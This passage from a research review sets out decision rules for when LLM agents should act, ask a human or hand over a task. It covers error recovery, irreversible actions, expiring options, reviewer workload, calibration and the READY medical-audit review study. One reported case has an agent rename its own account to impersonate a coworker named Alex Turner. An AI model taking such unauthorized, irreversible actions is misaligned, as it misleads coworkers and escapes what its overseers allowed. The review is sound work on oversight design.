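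It holds for any kind of dependence, but the later factors are hard to estimate because few runs get that far without an error. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Lin and colleagues found that multiplying the separate step accuracies understated the agents' reliability at every length beyond the first few steps. This agrees with the result for the linked subtasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats independent errors as a useful baseline, not an established law. It reports instead that a run either goes well or goes badly wrong, for reasons researchers can't yet reliably predict.

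### Recovering from errors

Both formulas assume that one error is fatal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of recovery with a simple model. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. An agent that finds and fixes its mistakes can use a lower threshold, because many of its errors do no harm beyond the work of fixing them.

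An uncorrected error can also make the next one more likely. Wang and colleagues report that edits by a GPT-4 coding agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of this drop. Sinha and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment in which they planted wrong outputs in a model's history and found that its later accuracy fell.

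To see where errors begin, Wang and colleagues had the language model Claude analyze 95 failed runs. In the median run, the error began 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Every run in the sample had failed, so the figures can't show how often agents recover. They do suggest having a separate model look for evidence the agent has ignored. Going back to a saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, mainly because the agent would have repeated the same bad plan.

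### Actions that nobody can undo

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent's memory would not have restored the account's original name.

Chow's rule can handle such actions if the designer sets a separate threshold for each. Suppose a question costs $2 and always gets the right answer. If a misnamed file costs $10 to fix, the agent should rename it without asking when it is more than 80% sure. If a payment to the wrong account loses $1,000, the agent should be more than 99.8% sure before paying without asking. Recognizing which actions are irreversible is harder, because a command that is harmless in a test database may have permanent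 effects in a live one.

Designers can also make errors less harmful. When an agent receives no confirmation of a payment, the payment may still have gone through, and retrying may send it twice. In UndoBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simple retries duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, LIMBO, giving every request an identifier so that the receiving service could ignore repeats reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%.

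Even with equal error costs, the riskiest run is not always the one that most needs help. As with a classifier's fallible helper, what matters is how much a person would improve the outcome. Lin and colleagues call this improvement the intervention advantage,

A(h) = E[U | intervene, h] − E[U | continue, h],

where h is the history of the run so far and U is the value of the outcome. With the cost of help included in U, the person should intervene when A(h) is positive. This solves the problem in theory, but researchers have no standard methods or benchmarks for estimating it.

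### Options that expire during the wait

An agent's options may change while it waits for an answer, unlike an image that a classifier has passed to a clerk. Suppose an agent has found a $300 fare and is 80% sure of the travel dates, but the fare will be $400 by the time its user replies. If it books now, it has a 20% chance of having to buy another ticket at $400. The expected cost is $300 + 0.2 × $400 = $380, so booking now is cheaper than waiting. If the fare will rise only to $330, booking now costs $366 in expectation and waiting costs $330, so the agent should ask.

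Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, study problems in which information improves over time while options disappear. They separate actions that are about to expire from actions that will still be available later, and for the second kind they compare the information gain with the delay cost. The information gain is how much better the agent can choose after the next piece of news. The delay cost is an upper limit on what it loses by carrying out the same choice later. If the delay cost is no greater than the information gain, the agent can restrict its current choice to the expiring actions, which include waiting for the news. The travel agent should therefore decide about the fare now, but leave the choice of seat until the user replies. If the delay cost is greater, the test is inconclusive, and the agent has to compare the actions one by one.

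In one simulation, a shop can order from a cheap supplier that stops taking orders before a new demand forecast arrives, or from a more expensive one that stays open. At first, waiting to use the expensive supplier cost nothing. Policies that had to wait earned 132.5 more on average than policies that could order from either supplier at any time (95% interval 56.6 to 213.0). Removing options can't improve the best possible policy, so the gain came from making the problem easier to learn.

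The researchers then added a surcharge for late orders. When it exceeded about 0.54 per unit, some situations required an early order from the expensive supplier. At surcharges of 1 and above, a policy that kept such orders available when its bounds could not rule them out did better than one that always waited, and its lead grew with the surcharge.

This repair depends on a model that can bound the information gain and the loss from delay. An inventory simulation provides such a model, but an agent on the open web often has to guess when an offer will end or how long its user will take to answer. The experiments covered ordering, cash management and mazes, so they do not show how well a language model would apply the rule.

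### The helper's limited attention

Suppose an agent handles 200 episodes a day and asks one question in each, but its helper can answer only 80 questions a day carefully. If the helper's accuracy stays constant up to that limit, the designer can raise the penalty for asking until the agent asks only the 80 most valuable questions. This is the same fix as using a limit on human review to set a classifier's rejection penalty.

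The problem is harder if each question makes the helper a little less careful with the others. Suppose an additional question takes $2 of the helper's time and lowers accuracy on 80 other questions by 0.1 percentage points. If an error costs $50, the added errors cost 80 × 0.001 × $50 = $4 on average. Asking therefore costs $6, and an agent that counts only the $2 will ask too often.

To set this penalty, the designer has to measure how the helper performs under different workloads, because the helper's own impression may be misleading. In a controlled study that Wang and colleagues cite, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message. They had run generic checks that could not reveal those defects.

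### Work that resumes after the answer

Chow's machine is finished with an image once it abstains. An agent that asks a question usually gets an answer and carries on, so it still faces the risks of the remaining steps.

Let a completed task be worth 1, and let V be the chance of completing it once the current step is right. Suppose an error at this step ruins the task, and a question costs d and always gets the right answer. Acting without asking is then worth pV, where p is the chance of getting the step right, and asking is worth V − d. The agent should act without asking when

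p > 1 − d/V.

When V is 1, meaning the rest of the task is certain to succeed, this is Chow's rule, and with d = 0.1 the threshold is 0.90. The threshold falls to 0.875 when V is 0.8 and to 0.75 when V is 0.4, because a question is worth less when the task is more likely to fail anyway.

An answer can also help with later steps. Knowing which dates are flexible helps the agent book the hotel as well as the flight. If the answer raises V from 0.8 to 0.95, asking is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, while acting without asking is worth at most 0.8, so the agent should ask even if it is certain about the current step.

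The Bellman equation covers all of this if "ask and continue" and "hand over the task" are separate actions. Estimating V is still difficult because V depends on how the agent will act and ask later.

### When the policy changes the data

A designer may set a threshold using logs of an agent that never asked for help. Once the agent starts asking, it reaches states that the logs did not contain. Suppose 80 of 100 tasks are easy and 20 are hard. In the logs, the hard tasks all failed early, so the later steps come only from easy tasks, where the agent's confident actions were right 98% of the time. With help, the hard tasks also reach the later steps, but the agent's confident actions on them are right only 80% of the time. The average accuracy of confident actions at the later steps falls to 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 80% = 94.4%, so the risk nearly triples, from 2% to 5.6%, with the same agent and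 threshold.

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system repeatedly overrides an agent's choices. They used ToolSandbox, a benchmark for agents that use software tools and converse with a user, and saved the environment at 1,036 decision points. From copies of each saved state, they made the agent take each available kind of action for one turn: asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. The agent then finished the task in its usual way. They scored each of the 3,115 resulting outcomes as success minus penalties for interaction and for unauthorized irreversible actions.

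Always asking the user scored 0.165 less than the best single kind of action, and always making an irreversible change scored 0.210 less. Always looking something up came within 0.007 of the best. A small model, the controller, was trained to choose among the four kinds of action. On task families held out from training, it beat the best single kind by 0.0092, about 8% of what perfect choices would have gained.

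But these better choices led to worse results when the controller stayed in charge for whole tasks. It overrode the agent at 93% of decision points, and the benchmark's overall score fell by 0.0707. The researchers then had it return control to the agent permanently once it proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. With this change, it overrode the agent at 23% of decision points, and the score rose by 0.0344.

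The likely reason is that each training outcome measured the effect of one forced action before the agent returned to its usual behavior, so the data did not cover repeated overrides within a run. Liu, Jiao and colleagues did not establish that the controller's choices caused the improvement in the version that stopped. A schedule that always forced the same kind of action, about as often as the controller intervened, gained 0.0082, and the difference between their gains was within the range of chance. The 95% interval for the gain averaged over task families also included zero. Unauthorized irreversible actions became more common with the controller, so the higher score does not mean the agent was safer.

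The training outcomes were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the procedure, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. On a second benchmark, τ²-bench, the scoring made handing over look best. The researchers stopped each run after a fixed number of turns, and the benchmark gave zero to any run that had not ended by itself. Only a handover ended a run immediately, and controllers trained on these scores handed over in all 6,771 test decisions. The researchers drew no conclusion about the method from this test.

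A valid repair is to freeze the whole policy, including its rules for asking, and run it on new tasks. Any change to the policy requires new runs. Each episode counts as one case, regardless of its number of steps, and the usual guarantees apply if the tasks are independent and resemble future ones. If 20 episodes of 50 steps each contain no failure, the designer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of episodes fail, even though the agent took 1,000 steps without a fatal error.

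### Confidence in what?

An agent may be 99% sure that a search command is valid, 80% sure that the search will find the right file, and 50% sure that it will complete the task. Chow's rule requires the probability of the event that determines the cost. If a failed task costs money, the agent should apply the rule to its 50% confidence in completing the task, not its 99% confidence in the command.

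In the linked-subtask experiment, 219 runs on the 20-subtask chains failed. In 169 of them (77%), the agent left the online service in the correct final state but gave a wrong or incomplete answer. Nearly all of these 169 cases came from two of the simulated services, so the share may be much lower on other services. There were only seven failed runs in which the agent asked for clarification or reported that it was stuck.

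Lin and colleagues compared confidence with final success at several points during runs of up to 50 steps, using four models in three experiments. The models' stated confidence did not consistently do better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Combining the results from all the points also hid overconfidence late in the runs.

As with the clean and smudged prints, confidence can be calibrated on average but too high for one group. Suppose an agent reports 70% confidence 300 times early on and 100 times later. If it succeeds after 80% of the early reports and 40% of the late ones, its overall success rate is 70%, which matches its confidence. But an operator who relies on a late report to approve a final, irreversible action would expect a 30% risk of failure when the risk is 60%.

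A partial fix is to calibrate confidence against the final result separately for early and late steps. This requires many complete runs, and late steps have the least data because only the longer runs reach them. The groups also differ, since runs still going after 40 steps may involve harder tasks than those that finished after ten.

### Counting steps or episodes

The simplest risk–coverage curve for an agent treats each finished episode as one case. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports that discarding the least confident 10% of episodes raised accuracy by an average of 4.8 percentage points across 36 test settings. For Gemini 3.5 Flash on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 89.2%. Discarding only failures would have raised it to 89.4%, so nearly all the discarded episodes were failures.

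If the agent can ask for help midway, coverage depends on whether the designer counts steps or episodes. Suppose it asks one question in each of 100 episodes, and each episode has 50 steps. Coverage is 98% if the designer counts steps taken without help, but 0% if the designer counts episodes completed without help.

| Where the questions fall | Steps without help | Episodes without help |
|---|---|---|
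| One in each episode | 98% | 0% |
| At random | 98% | about 36% |
| All in two episodes | 98% | 98% |

Someone who has to be available during every episode would learn little from the first column of percentages.

Counting steps also gives long episodes more weight. If 90 episodes of 10 steps succeed and 10 episodes of 200 steps fail, the failed episodes are 10% of all episodes but contain 69% of all steps. Episodes are usually the better unit because the user cares about the finished task. Steps are useful for estimating the helper's workload.

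A designer can draw the curve for finished episodes from one set of runs, because the decision to accept a result comes after the agent has stopped. When the agent can abstain midway, each threshold needs its own runs. Lin and colleagues point out that the area under the resulting curve ignores partial work and irreversible actions, so a handover before a payment counts the same as one after it. Plotting the average total cost per episode against the number of questions avoids this problem if the designer can express all the costs in one unit.

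### What similar accuracy can hide

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used finished episodes to decide how much human review an agent needs. Their method, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), picks the cheapest review policy that meets a target on one set of cases, then tests it on another. They applied it to 16 systems and 750 medical-record audits. In one audit, the agent determines whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the record and gives a verdict with a stated confidence, and a clinician reviews the case if the confidence is below a threshold.

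The researchers wanted 76% of the final verdicts to be right, including those from review. They set each threshold on 375 cases, aiming for 81% to leave a margin, and tested it on the other 375. They assumed the clinicians would be right 90% of the time.

| System | Accuracy without review | Share reviewed | Accuracy with review | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
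| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence was worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Using confidence to choose cases reduced the review work a good deal for Sonnet 5 and less for GPT-5.4. With random selection, clinicians would have had to review about 49% of Sonnet 5's cases and 48% of GPT-5.4's to reach 81%.

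GLM-5.2 needed the least review but failed the test because its lower bound was below 76%. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target with the five-point margin was the one that sent everything to review. Across all the targets tested, 95% of the policies passed with the margin and 46% passed without it.

The exact review shares deserve some caution. Both Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 ended well above the target, partly because their confidence scores allowed only certain thresholds. No clinician reviewed the cases that the policies referred, and the assumed 90% clinician accuracy may be too high for cases that the agents found difficult. Sonnet 5's policy would still have passed with clinicians who were right 67.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4's would have needed 80.5%.

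READY's audits fit Chow's theory fairly well, because the agent finishes before anyone decides whether to accept its verdict. Chatrath and colleagues note that if a person can step in earlier, saved runs are no longer enough to compare review policies. The designer has to run or simulate each policy, since a different policy would have produced different runs.
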